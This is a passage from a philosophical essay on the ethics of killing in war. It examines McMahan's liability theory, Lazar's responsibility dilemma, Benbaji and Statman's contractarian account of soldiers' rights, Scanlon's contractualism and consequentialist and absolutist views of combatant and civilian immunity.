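The more important disagreement is about who may help the civilians. McMahan says third parties may not. But if the pilot is liable, there is no obvious objection to a neutral air-defence crew shooting him down, or to an enemy crew doing so if the civilians live on the enemy's side of the border. Even so, Steinhoff's claim doesn't restore Walzer's general equality. Liability is relative to a purpose, so the pilot might be liable to be killed to save those civilians but not to help a conquest. An infantryman defending his trench, with no civilians nearby, would not be liable on this ground.

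### The responsibility dilemma

Under McMahan's criterion, most unjust combatants are liable because they contribute to killing people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. Just combatants aren't liable, because their threats are justified. The truck driver would be liable, even if he never fires a gun, as long as his country is the aggressor and he could have known that he might be supporting an unjust war.

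Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, argues that this result depends on a very low threshold of responsibility. He imagines a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man who has just lost his job. The man then uses it to attack his former boss. The gunsmith had no idea what he intended, but selling weapons is risky, so she is slightly responsible for the attack. If the boss could save himself only by using her as a shield, McMahan's theory would seem to allow it. The truck driver's position is similar, except that he knows his fuel is for a war.

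In his early work, McMahan held that combatants are liable to be killed only if they are culpable. He accepted that this might make just wars impossible in practice, since many soldiers on the unjust side are not to blame. By *Killing in War* (2009), he required only responsibility, a lower standard. He added that the great majority of unjust combatants are culpable to some degree, so just combatants may presume that all of them are. He also maintained that very few civilians are liable, but Lazar argues that McMahan can't consistently hold this while treating unjust combatants in general as liable.

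One reason is that many soldiers contribute very little. The American officer S. L. A. Marshall interviewed Allied soldiers after battles in the Second World War and claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of those with a chance to shoot had done so. Critics have disputed his methods, although Lazar cites other writers who accept the basic finding. Even if every rifleman had fired, many soldiers would not have, because armies also contain cooks, mechanics and clerks. Lazar's example is a Nimitz-class aircraft carrier, which has a crew of over 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft and about ten main weapons, so most of the crew never directly threaten anyone.

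Many unjust combatants also have good excuses. A government can hide the facts that show its war is unjust, for example by secretly provoking the attack it claims to be responding to. Experts disagree about what justifies an intervention, so we can hardly expect a nineteen-year-old soldier to know. During both Gulf Wars, Iraqi conscripts could be executed for deserting.

McMahan replies that people should be very sure of their cause before they kill for it, because killing the innocent is worse than failing to help them. Lazar answers that soldiers also have duties to protect their families and fellow citizens, and that refusing to fight can be a serious wrong. Lazar suggests that the interventions in Kosovo and Sierra Leone might never have taken place if everyone had followed McMahan's advice. He accepts that someone who knows his war is unjust has no such excuse.

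Many civilians contribute at least as much as these soldiers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, as much as 25 per cent of the population in modern industrialised countries works in war-related industries. Others pay taxes, vote for the government or encourage people to enlist. Some of them know that the war is unjust, and no one is threatening to shoot them if they stop contributing.

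So McMahan has to choose a threshold for liability. If slight responsibility for a small contribution is enough, the just side may target many civilians. If it isn't, many unjust combatants aren't liable either, and soldiers firing artillery or dropping bombs can't tell them apart from those who are. Just wars would then be possible in theory, but in practice nobody could fight one without intentionally killing people who had kept their right to life. This position is called contingent pacifism.

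### Can the account still protect civilians?

McMahan's most direct reply is that soldiers are more responsible than civilians. On his comparative theory, an unavoidable harm should fall on whoever is most responsible for it among those who could bear it. If a just combatant can save his comrades by killing either an enemy soldier or a civilian tax adviser, he should normally kill the soldier. But if killing the civilian is the only way to save them, the choice is between the tax adviser, who bears a little responsibility, and the comrades, who bear none. The reasoning applied to the motorist then implies that the combatant should kill the tax adviser.

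McMahan's principle of narrow proportionality, on which the harm we may do to someone depends on how responsible he is, might help here. Lazar illustrates it with a thief who is reaching for a vase. If the thief is culpable, the owner may break a bottle over his head, which is sure to stop him. If he is only slightly responsible, she should try kicking his shins first. Perhaps killing is too much to do to someone who has only paid taxes. But it would also be too much to do to the ship's cook, and Lazar accuses McMahan of a double standard for using the principle to spare civilians but not the soldiers who resemble them.

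Another reply is that killing civilians rarely helps to win a war. Lazar imagines a country that can repel an invasion conventionally at the cost of 20,000 innocent lives on its own side. It could instead bomb the aggressor's political and economic centres, which would kill 72,000 liable adults and 18,000 children but none of its own people. If harm to liable people doesn't count, the bombing is the better option, because it kills 2,000 fewer innocent people.

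Real strategists will seldom know anything so clear-cut, but we can't safely assume that such attacks never work. Lazar cites the political scientist Robert Pape, who examined thirteen completed suicide-terrorist campaigns between 1980 and 2003 and judged that seven had led to significant policy changes in the terrorists' favour. This is a reason to be uneasy about basing the protection of civilians on the claim that killing them is useless, even though it doesn't show that the attacks were necessary or that they caused the policy changes.

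Others accept that some civilians may be liable in principle, but argue that the law should forbid attacks on all civilians because soldiers would abuse any exception. Lazar, in *The Morality and Law of War*, compares this with a utilitarian who opposes slavery only because it never maximises happiness. Even if that were true, it would miss what is wrong with slavery. Defenders of the legal argument also have to explain why, if soldiers have a moral duty to save their comrades and could do so by killing a liable civilian, they must obey the law and let their comrades die.

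### Effort and complicity

Some philosophers try to show that ineffective soldiers are liable, rather than that civilians are not. Justice Everywhere's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* presents an argument that people who are morally responsible for trying to contribute to an unjust war are liable, whatever effect they have. This accounts well for a gunner who keeps missing, and would also cover the man with the unloaded gun. But it doesn't cover a soldier who deliberately fires over people's heads, and it seems to cover a munitions worker who takes extra shifts to support the war.

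McMahan has also suggested that unjust combatants may be liable because they are responsible for making just combatants reasonably believe that unjust combatants are liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this with a prankster who pretends to be a suicide bomber. A police officer who shot him would have an excellent excuse, but killing him still seems objectively wrong. Most just combatants are also equally responsible for making their enemies reasonably believe that just combatants are liable. If creating such a belief were enough for liability, it would support the equality between combatants that McMahan rejects.

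A more ambitious reply treats an army as a joint project. Bazargan-Forward (2013) argues in *Complicitous Liability in War* that everyone who enlists in an unjust war is complicit in it, and is therefore liable to be killed if that is necessary to avert an unjust threat from their side, however little they contribute. (Bazargan-Forward's other papers discussed here appeared under the name Bazargan.)

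The idea is plausible for small conspiracies. If twenty people agree to push a boulder off a cliff onto someone and then do it, each is liable even if the others could have managed without him. Each became responsible for what the group did when he joined the plan.

In *Complicity, collectives, and killing in war*, Lazar (2016) rejects the claim that complicity makes all unjust combatants, and only them, liable to be killed. Conscripts are a difficulty because they join under threat and may want no part in the war. Lazar also doubts that most liberals will accept that people can lose their right to life because of what others did. If they do accept it, it is unclear why only combatants should count as complicit. A newspaper owner who spends years campaigning for an invasion seems more committed to it than a conscript cook. One could make formal membership of the armed forces decisive, but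 then the theory looks much like Walzer's, applied only to the unjust side.

Complicity probably makes some soldiers liable who would otherwise not be. A volunteer who knows the war is unjust and spends it repairing tanks can't excuse himself by saying he never shot anyone. But no version of the complicity argument seems to cover every unjust combatant without also covering many civilians.

### Killing soldiers who are not liable

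Lazar's own solution is to accept that just armies will intentionally kill some people who are not liable. He sets a high threshold for liability, so nearly all civilians and many soldiers fall below it. He argues that killing a soldier who isn't liable, though wrong in itself, is less seriously wrong than killing such a civilian. A smaller good can therefore justify it, perhaps the good that an ordinary defensive war achieves, whereas only an emergency could justify intentionally killing innocent civilians.

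Much depends on whether killing soldiers is less bad than killing civilians. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Lazar points out that soldiers can usually avoid harm better than civilians can, and that they have a greater responsibility to restrain their comrades. Most would fight whether or not their cause was just, so those who respect other people's rights do so partly by luck. They also wear uniforms and stand between the enemy and their own civilians, in effect asking an enemy who insists on fighting to fight them instead.

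Tadros objects that people who risk their lives to protect others should be the last to suffer for it. Lazar replies that they are trying to draw fire away from civilians, so it would be perverse to treat their courage as a reason to shoot at the civilians instead. His reply explains why an attacker should prefer to shoot soldiers rather than civilians, but it explains less about why killing soldiers should be easier to justify. If a bodyguard steps in front of a child, a gunman who is going to shoot one of them should prefer to shoot the bodyguard, but it doesn't follow that shooting a bodyguard takes much less justification than shooting anyone else.

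How hard it is to justify killing innocent soldiers can affect whether a country may resist an invasion. Suppose it can stop the invasion only by killing 1,000 soldiers, 300 of whom are not liable. On Bazargan's illustrative ratio of ten lives saved for each one taken, killing those 300 would be justified only if it saved 3,000 people. If the ratio for innocent soldiers were five to one, saving 1,500 would be enough. Many invasions threaten more than 1,500 people, but a limited seizure of territory might not. Killing the 300 to prevent such a seizure would then be unjustified, unless protecting political independence can itself justify some killing.

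Despite these problems, combining liability with a lesser-evil justification for killing seems more promising than stretching liability to cover every enemy soldier. It doesn't require us to believe that a frightened conscript has forfeited his life by doing a small job badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, even McMahan had moved in this direction by 2014. On this view, a combatant may well have to be responsible for an unjust threat to be liable, but killing him can be permissible even if he isn't liable.

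The combined view permits unjust combatants to do more than McMahan's original theory did. If killing innocent soldiers is easier to justify than killing civilians, that strengthens Lazar's claim that unjust combatants may sometimes fight to protect their comrades or fellow citizens. McMahan's treatment of the bomber also supports this permission. He lets the civilians shoot back at the pilot, who wrongs them. If the truck driver is not liable and the artillery officer kills him as a lesser evil, she wrongs him in the same way, so it is hard to see why the driver may not shoot back at her.

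## Can soldiers give up the right to life by agreement?

Walzer's suggestion that soldiers consent to being targets is hard to defend, because many plainly don't consent and just combatants would gain nothing by doing so. In *War by Agreement*, Benbaji and Statman (2019) try to save the idea by arguing that states have made a bargain about how to fight. On their account, people join this bargain by becoming soldiers, and so give up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers, whichever side is in the right. Benbaji and Statman largely accept McMahan's view of what morality would require without such a bargain, but they argue that the bargain exists.

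### A swerve on the road and in the desert

Suppose Ann is driving when something unexpected blocks her lane. She will die unless she swerves into the oncoming lane, where she would hit and kill Beth. Most people think Ann must stay in her lane, even though she will die. Now suppose she swerves anyway, and Beth can avoid the collision only by driving into an abyss. Beth is permitted to stay in her lane, although she knows the crash will kill Ann.

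Benbaji and Statman then move the two drivers to the Sahara, where there are no lanes and no rules about who gives way. An animal is standing in front of Ann, and she can save herself only by turning into Beth's path. They think Ann may turn and Beth may also do what she must to survive, because neither has a better claim to the strip of sand they both need.

The main difference between the road and the desert is a convention, and a rather arbitrary one, since everybody could have driven on the other side. Yet Ann wrongs Beth by turning on the road but not in the desert. Benbaji and Statman conclude that the convention changes what the drivers owe each other. They deny that Ann's wrong is just that she broke the law, because people break traffic laws every day and hardly anyone minds, whereas Ann would have done something close to homicide.

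The cases show that a convention can settle who wrongs whom, but it is less clear how. McMahan could say that the drivers have the same basic rights in both places and that the convention changes the facts. People on a road rely on the lanes, so a driver who leaves hers creates a danger that others had no reason to expect. Soldiers would also have to give up far more than motorists do, because a rule that lets soldiers kill each other permits them to target people, and traffic rules don't permit anyone to aim at another driver.

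### What a rule needs before it can shift rights

Not every convention has this power. Benbaji and Statman set three conditions, which they call Mutual Benefit, Fairness and Actuality.

A rule is mutually beneficial if everyone it covers could expect to gain from it on the evidence available when they accepted it. The rule of the road benefits Ann in this sense even though she dies because of it, since she was safer on a road with lanes when she set out. The parties know their own sex, wealth and religion but not the future, whereas the people in John Rawls's thought experiment choose principles of justice without knowing such things about themselves. The rule also needn't be the best one imaginable. If driving on the left turned out to be slightly safer, people would still be obliged to drive on the right wherever everyone else did.

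Mutual benefit isn't enough to make an agreement binding, because people in a desperate position can benefit from terrible terms. Slaves might promise to obey if their masters promise not to beat them, and both groups would be better off. But the slaves would still owe their masters nothing and could drive them out if they got the chance. A rule therefore has no moral force if it creates or entrenches unjust inequality.

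Finally, most members of the community must follow the rule. Benbaji and Statman treat habitual compliance with a fair and beneficial rule as tacit consent to it, much as a boxer consents to blows by entering the ring. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *War by Agreement* contrasts this with Rawls's view that a rule can bind people who never accepted it if they would accept it under ideal conditions.

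Benbaji and Statman think social roles can shift rights in the same way. They imagine an executioner in a basically decent country who has good reason to believe his prisoner is innocent. In their view, the state violates the prisoner's right to life but the executioner does not, because society has given courts the job of deciding guilt. The exemption does not apply if the regime is not decent, so it gave Adolf Eichmann no defence. They add that an executioner who knows the prisoner is innocent ought to refuse.

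This combination is uncomfortable. Surely a prisoner could say "You are wronging me" to someone who killed him knowing he was innocent. The example matters because soldiers are more like the executioner than like Ann and Beth.

### Why states would want obedient soldiers

The argument that an equal permission to kill benefits everyone starts from the observation that decent states would be best off if they all disarmed, but no authority could make them. Each state therefore needs an army that fights when ordered, so that it can defend itself. If soldiers had to satisfy themselves that their cause was just before they fired, they would respond more slowly, and aggressors would be harder to deter. Soldiers share in the security that obedient armies provide, and they bear the extra danger for only a few years before others replace them.

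Benbaji and Statman also argue that enemies must be able to enforce the rules against each other. The two sides can often agree on whether someone shot prisoners, but hardly ever on whose war is just. If soldiers were allowed to kill only unjust combatants, each army would treat the deaths on its own side as crimes and retaliate, and the fighting would escalate.

Benbaji and Statman consider the rule fair because no state can know in advance that it will lose by it, although they concede that stateless nations without armies complicate this. Finlay (2022) objects in *Ethics, Force, and Power* that the theory requires a symmetrical distribution of power between states. He also thinks that states should treat wars against indecent states as the standard case, which leads to an ethics closer to McMahan's. In *Response to Five Critics*, Benbaji and Statman argue that equal rules benefit weak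 and strong parties alike. This is hard to believe of a small country whose large neighbour has already invaded it twice, because its citizens have a good idea which side of the next war they will be on, and the theory doesn't require them to disregard that knowledge.

The law almost everywhere lets soldiers obey an order to go to war without checking whether the cause is just, and this is widely known. Soldiers accept the terms of the role by taking it up.

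If all this is right, the artillery officer does not wrong the truck driver even if her country is the aggressor. In that case, her state violates his right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee divides legal responsibility in roughly the same way.

Benbaji and Statman claim that their theory also explains why soldiers may not fake a surrender. Tamar, a hostage, pretends to faint, grabs a terrorist's pistol when he comes to help, and shoots him and his accomplice. Bob, a soldier on the just side, walks out with a white flag so that his comrades can shoot the enemies who come to capture him. Most of us would admire Tamar but be disgusted by Bob, although Bob's enemies threaten him as unjustly as the terrorists threaten Tamar. Benbaji and Statman say that Bob gave up the right to such tricks when he became a soldier. A simpler explanation is that if soldiers faked surrenders, nobody would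 dare to accept a real one, which gives Bob a strong reason to refrain even if he never agreed to anything.

### Would soldiers do better under a different rule?

McMahan thinks potential soldiers would have more reason to accept a rule that required them to try to find out whether their cause was just, and to fight only if they could reasonably believe it was. His reason is that there would be fewer unjust wars, and fewer soldiers would die in them. He asks us to imagine how different things would have been if German soldiers had not seen themselves as functionaries with a job to do.

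Benbaji and Statman reply that governments would adapt. They think soldiers in democracies can judge wars fairly well partly because their governments can already count on obedience and so have no need to indoctrinate them. If soldiers obeyed only when they believed a war was just, states would put more effort into propaganda, and unjust states would be more willing to lie. Just wars would also become harder to fight. A pilot ordered to launch a justified surprise attack might refuse until somebody dispelled her doubts, which would take time. Their main argument is that a state can deter enemies by bluffing that it might start a war it has no right to start, but the bluff is much less credible if its soldiers are not permitted to fight in such a war.

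In his interview with The Open University, McMahan grants that his rule might reduce efficiency somewhat. But he expects little hesitation where it would do the most harm, because people whose country is being invaded don't wonder for long whether they may resist. People more easily doubt a war half a world away. Soldiers who had to decide quickly at first can also learn more as the war goes on. Benbaji and Statman answer that soldiers always have a motive to find their war unjust, since refusing to fight keeps them out of danger.

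It is hard to say who is right, because both sides rely mostly on guesses about how governments and soldiers would behave. The argument about bluffing seems the weakest. An aggressor can use a credible threat of unjust war to extort concessions from its neighbours, so we can't assume that credibility benefits everyone.

The two sides also disagree less about the law than they seem to. Benbaji (2011) notes in *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience* that McMahan doesn't want to make it a crime for soldiers to take part in an aggressive war. McMahan wants soldiers to learn from the law that they have a duty not to. Benbaji and Statman allow states to let their own soldiers refuse wars that they find unjust. But they don't allow a state to keep an obedient army while treating its enemies' obedient soldiers as criminals. That seems right, but it only supports immunity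 from prosecution.

### Does joining an army amount to consent?

Benbaji and Statman can get from legal immunity to moral permission only if soldiers have given up their right to life. McMahan compares soldiers to someone who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood, which suggests that they have only taken a risk. He also imagines a Pole who enlists in 1939. The man wears a uniform so that the Germans will shoot at him and not at civilians, but he insists that he is not giving them permission to shoot anyone.

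Benbaji and Statman answer that the terms of a role do not depend on what the person taking it up believes. A couple who marry in the false belief that marriage is permanent can still divorce, because the law fixes what they have agreed to. A man who thinks his wedding is a ceremony for joining the Freemasons hasn't consented to marriage, but recruits hardly ever make such a basic mistake.

This reply would work if the law clearly stated that soldiers permit their enemies to kill them. The law makes the Polish soldier a lawful target and doesn't treat a German soldier as a criminal merely for shooting him. But if Haque is right that the law merely exempts unjust combatants from punishment for such killings, then the legal definition of a soldier's role doesn't include permission to kill him, and the Pole couldn't have accepted that permission by taking on the role.

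It is harder to show that conscripts agreed to give up their right to life. Benbaji and Statman point out that some conscripts serve willingly. For the rest, they borrow the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea that a coerced decision is still a decision, and the reluctant conscript did choose the army over punishment. They compare him to a man who enters a boxing ring because he desperately needs money to save his child, and who still can't complain when his opponent hits him.

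Benbaji and Statman also mention a man who hands his wallet to a mugger, but the example seems to support McMahan more than them. The man chooses to hand it over, yet the mugger gains no right to the money. The boxer is different because his opponent played no part in his plight. His case may resemble that of a conscript in the aggressor's army, whose own government coerced him. It doesn't resemble that of a conscript on the defending side, who may be in uniform only because the other army invaded. The invader is then more like the mugger than the boxer's opponent. Benbaji and Statman most need the defending conscript's consent, because many of the aggressor's soldiers may be liable to be killed even without consenting.

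### Can a soldier take the permission back?

Even if a soldier has consented to give up his right to life, he may be able to withdraw that consent. We usually let people do so when they learn something new, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks why a just combatant couldn't do the same once he is fighting a just war. It also raises the case of someone who enlists only to fight in a particular just war, and who has no reason to waive the right.

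Thomas Hurka, who defends a version of the consent argument for volunteers, considers a related objection, that nobody can sign away his life. In his example, A pays B $100,000 a year for ten years in return for the right to kill B afterwards. Many would say that A still may not kill B. Hurka thinks enlistment is different because the soldier keeps his right to fight back, his enemies also give up their right not to be killed, and he can end the arrangement at any time by deserting or surrendering. He would probably go to prison, but that is better than being killed. On this view, a soldier keeps renewing his consent for as long as he chooses to remain a soldier.

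Hurka lets soldiers revoke the permission, but only if they stop fighting. A Peshmerga fighter could withdraw it only by abandoning the Yazidis he was trying to rescue. He would presumably want to keep fighting while denying that Islamic State had any right to kill him, and Hurka's account doesn't allow that. Desertion is also hardly an option for a conscript whose government executes deserters.

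Benbaji and Statman insist that the victims of an invasion are still bound by an agreement that the invader has broken, which is also puzzling. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think the agreement itself covers breaches, for example by permitting limited retaliation. This is sensible when an army breaks a rule about prisoners. It is less convincing when the invader has broken the promise not to attack, because soldiers supposedly gave up their rights partly to make that promise enforceable.

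### People outside the bargain

Costa Rica has no army. Benbaji and Statman accept that invaders would wrong Costa Rican civilians who took up arms by killing them, but would not wrong soldiers who resisted an equally unjust invasion of Nicaragua. They are willing to accept this result because they think organisation changes people's rights in many areas of life, including banks and prisons.

Non-state fighters raise a similar problem. Benbaji and Statman extend parts of their account to some stateless nations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the relevant conventions would not bind groups outside them. The parties to such a conflict would have to rely on the rights that people have without any agreement. Civilians who contributed substantially to an unjust war might then lose their immunity, because in Benbaji and Statman's view the agreement guarantees that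 immunity.

The entry's most serious objection concerns civilians on the just side. Unlike soldiers, people who live next to a fuel depot do nothing that resembles consent, and armies can rarely fight without killing some civilians. Benbaji set this question aside in his 2011 article. In the book, he and Statman answer that citizens who accept their state's legal system authorise the state to make agreements for them, including one that gives up their right not to be killed as a side effect of lawful attacks.

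A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people can accept a legal system out of habit, fear or self-interest while thinking its rules are wrong. Such acceptance seems too weak to authorise anyone to give up their right to life for them, especially in a dictatorship. Benbaji and Statman could reply that a dictator's signature counts only if decent people would have made the same agreement for themselves. But then his signature makes no difference, because a good agreement binds his citizens whether he signs it or not. The theory would then rest on what people would have agreed to rather than on an actual agreement.

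### What could a conscript reasonably reject?

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) does not require an actual agreement. Roughly, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. Philosophers often call this view "contractualism" and reserve "contractarianism" for theories like Benbaji and Statman's, in which the parties bargain for their own advantage. Some use "contractualism" for both.

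Bargaining power doesn't matter in Scanlon's theory. Slaves could reasonably reject the deal with their masters, however much it improved their lives, because they could insist on a principle that forbids slavery. To decide whether someone can reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burden it puts on him with the burden that the alternatives would put on each other person, taken one at a time. We may not add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one, though someone who defended rules only by their results might do so.

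This leaves open whether the burden is the risk of dying or the death itself. Suppose an eighteen-year-old expects his country to conscript him. To use invented figures, he has a 1% chance of dying in a war if soldiers on both sides may kill each other, and a 1.5% chance under McMahan's rule, because aggressors would be harder to deter. If we compare the risks before any war begins, he has no reason to reject the equal permission. If McMahan is right about the effects and the figures are reversed, he does have a reason to reject it. When Scanlon's test is applied to risks in advance, it therefore gives much the same answer as Mutual Benefit and depends on the same disputed facts.

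Five years later, he is the truck driver. Another country has invaded his, and an officer in the invading army can see him on her screen. If she may kill him, he loses his life. If she may not, she has to disobey an order and might go to prison. Because his burden is greater, he can reasonably reject a principle that lets her kill him. Telling him that he once had a 99% chance of surviving would not answer his objection.

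One could object that McMahan's rule would have victims too. With the first set of figures, more conscripts would die under it than under the legal rule, and each would have as strong a complaint as the driver. Scanlon allows numbers to break ties between equally strong complaints, which favors the legal rule when we compare the two rules as a whole. But the officer wouldn't kill any of those other conscripts by sparing the driver, and a single refusal would hardly affect how well armies deter aggression. The objection is a better argument for keeping the legal rule than for thinking that the officer doesn't wrong the driver by killing him.

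In his book, Scanlon counts a burden in full for the person who bears it, however unlikely it was. This has awkward results outside war. Anyone who runs a railway long enough will almost certainly cause a death, and the victim's complaint would seem to outweigh the convenience of every passenger. Johann Frick and other contractualists therefore prefer to judge complaints in advance, by the risk each person faces.

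However, judging in advance gives strange results when the killing is deliberate. Suppose hospitals killed a randomly chosen healthy person whenever his organs could save five others, as in the "survival lottery" that John Harris described in 1975. Everyone's chance of a long life might go up, so nobody could complain beforehand, but most of us think the lottery would wrong the people it selected. Frick tries to avoid this result by requiring each stage of a policy to be justifiable to everyone at that stage. But when the officer is about to fire, the driver faces almost certain death, so he can complain again. His death is also more like one in the lottery than one on the railway, because she is aiming at him.

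The comparison changes if the driver is supplying the invasion and the officer is defending her country. The people his fuel would help to kill also stand to lose their lives, so he can't reject the permission to kill him just by pointing to his own death. Some other consideration has to decide between their claims and his, and it seems relevant that he is helping to cause their deaths, even if unwillingly. If the fuel would make no difference to whether anyone else lived or died, killing him for it would be much harder to justify.

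## Can the consequences alone justify killing combatants?

On most theories, it matters whether the truck driver's fuel affects who lives and dies. For a consequentialist, who judges acts or rules by their results, hardly anything else matters. The driver's death counts as a harm, just as a child's would, and the artillery officer has to weigh it against what killing him would prevent.

A purely consequentialist justification is simpler than a lesser-evil one. It doesn't start from the driver's right to life, so even a small net saving of lives would be enough to justify the killing.

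### Weighing one death against others

In the act-based version of the theory, the officer applies the test to each decision. For every option, including doing nothing, she works out:

net benefit = expected harm averted − expected harm done

She then chooses the option with the highest net benefit. Suppose the fuel would lead to three deaths on average. A strike that is certain to stop it averts three deaths and causes one, so its net benefit is two lives. If cratering the road has an 80% chance of stopping the fuel and kills nobody, its net benefit is 2.4 lives, so she should crater the road. This comparison replaces the separate tests of proportionality and necessity.

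"Harm" has to include more than deaths, since a conquest may leave millions of people living under tyranny. The justice of the war therefore affects the calculation, because destroying fuel may help to end an invasion or help it succeed, depending on whose fuel it is. Act consequentialists therefore have no reason to accept the moral equality of combatants. But they distinguish between the drivers carrying each side's fuel only by what would follow from killing them, and they don't think it matters in itself whether either driver is responsible for anything.

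So liability has no basic role in the theory, though it could have a derived one. Richard Brandt made a similar point about rights in a talk at the West Point military academy, published in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (Rains and McRee 1980). Brandt was a utilitarian, which is a consequentialist who wants to maximise everyone's well-being, counting each person equally. Following John Stuart Mill, he said that someone has a right, roughly, if other people are morally bound to treat him in certain ways. Utilitarianism determines what people are morally bound to do, so it also determines what rights they have. But then we have to work out the consequences before we know whether the driver has a right to life, and we can't explain why the officer may kill him by saying that he has lost that right.

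### Shooting the wife and sparing the attackers

In *War and Massacre*, Thomas Nagel (1972) imagines a man throwing grenades at your machine-gun position while his wife and children stand nearby. You could shoot him, or you could shoot his family, which would distract him long enough for you to capture him.

Suppose, to simplify, that only his wife is there and that there are five of you. If you shoot at the man, you will kill him, but there is a 10% chance that he kills all five of you first. If you shoot his wife, you will certainly capture him alive. Shooting the man averts 4.5 deaths on average and causes one, for a net benefit of 3.5 lives. Shooting his wife averts five and causes one, for a net benefit of four. By the formula, you should shoot his wife, although she is no danger to anyone.

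The formula can also favor attackers over their victim. If three men attack a woman with knives and she can survive only by shooting all of them, defending herself saves one life and ends three, a net benefit of minus two. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero, so the formula implies that she should let them kill her, which hardly anyone believes.

A consequentialist will reply that these sums leave out important consequences. The three men may kill again, and if victims had to give way to groups, murderers would have a good reason to form them. Shooting soldiers' wives would encourage the enemy to do the same. Nagel agrees that there are strong utilitarian reasons to respect widely accepted limits, because an exception that works once may set a disastrous precedent.

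In real wars, such effects will often be large enough to change the answer. But suppose nobody would ever find out that the wife had been shot, and the three attackers would never hurt anyone else. Shooting the wife would still seem wrong, and the woman under attack would still seem entitled to defend herself.

Another reply is to count an attacker's death for less. If it counted for a fifth of anyone else's, the deaths of the three men would count as 0.6 of a life, less than the one life saved, and shooting the grenade-thrower would have a higher net benefit (4.3) than shooting his wife (4). However, we would need a reason for the discount, and the obvious reason is that the attackers are liable. Even with the discount, shooting the wife would again be better if shooting at the man had only a 50% chance of saving your group, because its net benefit would fall to 2.3.

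### Nagel's objection

Nagel thinks the mistake is to count the wife's death in the calculation at all. He defends a qualified form of what he calls absolutism, the view that no consequences can justify certain acts. One of these is murder, which he defines as deliberately killing the harmless. Absolutism requires people never to commit murder, but it doesn't require them to do whatever it takes to prevent it. A consequentialist therefore can't accommodate the view by counting murder as a bad outcome, because it would then be right to commit one murder to prevent two.

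The prohibition rests on the principle that we must be able to justify treating someone as an enemy by something about that person. Shooting the grenade-thrower responds to the danger he poses, whereas shooting his wife uses her to stop him. Nagel connects this principle with whether we could justify the act to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could tell his enemy, "It's either you or me." But it would be no justification to tell the people of Hiroshima that burning them would give their government an incentive to surrender.

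He admits that a utilitarian could offer the victims that justification and expect reasonable people to accept it. He answers that someone who treats another person horribly stands in a special relation to that person, and may have to defend the act in terms of that relation. He concedes that this answer needs much more development, but it still describes what seems wrong with shooting the wife better than any explanation based on precedents.

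Nagel's principle is less successful as a guide to who may be killed. By "innocent" he means "currently harmless", so we may attack a kind-hearted conscript driving a tank towards us but not a wicked hairdresser who supports the war. People who supply weapons are part of the threat, but people who supply food are not, because soldiers need food as human beings. A supply driver would presumably be a target when carrying fuel but not when carrying bread. The principle also doesn't explain why it was wrong to kill the Peshmerga fighters rescuing Yazidis, since they were not harmless. Someone who prefers McMahan's account of liability could still accept Nagel's objection to consequentialism, because responsibility for an unjust threat is also a fact about the person attacked.

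Nagel thinks that if refusing to kill the innocent would certainly lead to a catastrophe, it may become impossible to refuse, but killing them would still not be justified. A person may sometimes have no innocent choice, and Nagel doesn't claim that absolutism always tells us what to do. A consequentialist can fairly object that his view gives a commander no help when she most needs it.

### Giving soldiers a book to go by

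Rule consequentialists try to avoid the awkward cases by applying the test of consequences to rules rather than to individual killings. They tell soldiers to follow the best rules even when breaking one seems likely to do more good.

Brandt took this approach to war in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war* (1972). At West Point he argued that a local commander can't weigh long-run benefits and harms during combat, so "someone must give him a book to go by". His example was a rule from the US Army's manual that banned using an atomic weapon that would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. Brandt didn't endorse that figure, but he wanted rules of this kind, chosen to maximise the long-term well-being of everyone affected, including the enemy's civilians. He also thought nations would choose such rules if each expected to fight a war someday but didn't know whether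 it would be the stronger side.

Brandt denied that America could fight in whatever way minimized American deaths, because enemy soldiers are usually unwilling victims of their political system and "have a right to life just as much as American forces". He thought an army should kill no more of them than it has to, which is stricter than the traditional principles. Even so, he thought NATO could use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield if nothing else would stop a massive Soviet invasion.

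According to William Shaw, Brandt also favours banning acts that contribute little or nothing to victory, such as abusing prisoners. Armies lose little by accepting such a rule. Walzer objects that utilitarianism lacks creative power, by which I think he means that it can approve of rules we already have but wouldn't have produced them. Shaw thinks utilitarianism supplies the most plausible moral basis for those rules.

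A rule consequentialist also has to say what the officer should do if she is sure that breaking a good rule would save lives. If she should break it, the theory seems no different from the act-based version. If she should keep it, she lets people die to follow a rule meant to save lives.

R. M. Hare (1972), in *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, deals with such conflicts by separating two levels of moral thinking. We should teach people general principles with good consequences until these become part of their character, while more specific principles can help with particular cases. An officer who would never consider shooting prisoners will probably do less harm over a career than one who decides each time, because the second will often be frightened, angry or wrong about the facts. *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian* similarly holds that a utilitarian military leader would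 commit himself to the rules of conduct, and that instilling this commitment takes intensive training. The law of war also aims to reduce harm overall, but *The pseudo kindness of wartime lawbreakers* argues that the law's unqualified rules do not allow soldiers to break them as a lesser evil.

These are good reasons to train soldiers not to calculate consequences. But if an officer shot a prisoner and that saved lives, a utilitarian would have to say that her training should have stopped her from doing what turned out best, while most of us would say that she wronged the prisoner.

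George Mavrodes suggests in a 1975 article that the immunity of noncombatants is part of a convention that offers a morally better alternative to unrestricted war, rather than an independent moral rule. If countries could settle their disputes by a duel between two champions, only one person would need to die. Limiting the fighting to armies is a much less ambitious version of the same idea. On this view, a soldier can have a duty to spare civilians even if they are no more innocent than the conscripts he is shooting at.

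If a duty comes from a convention, it might lapse when the other side ignores the convention. But it is hard to believe that the enemy's massacres could remove the whole objection to massacring the enemy's children.

### Military necessity and the St. Petersburg assumption

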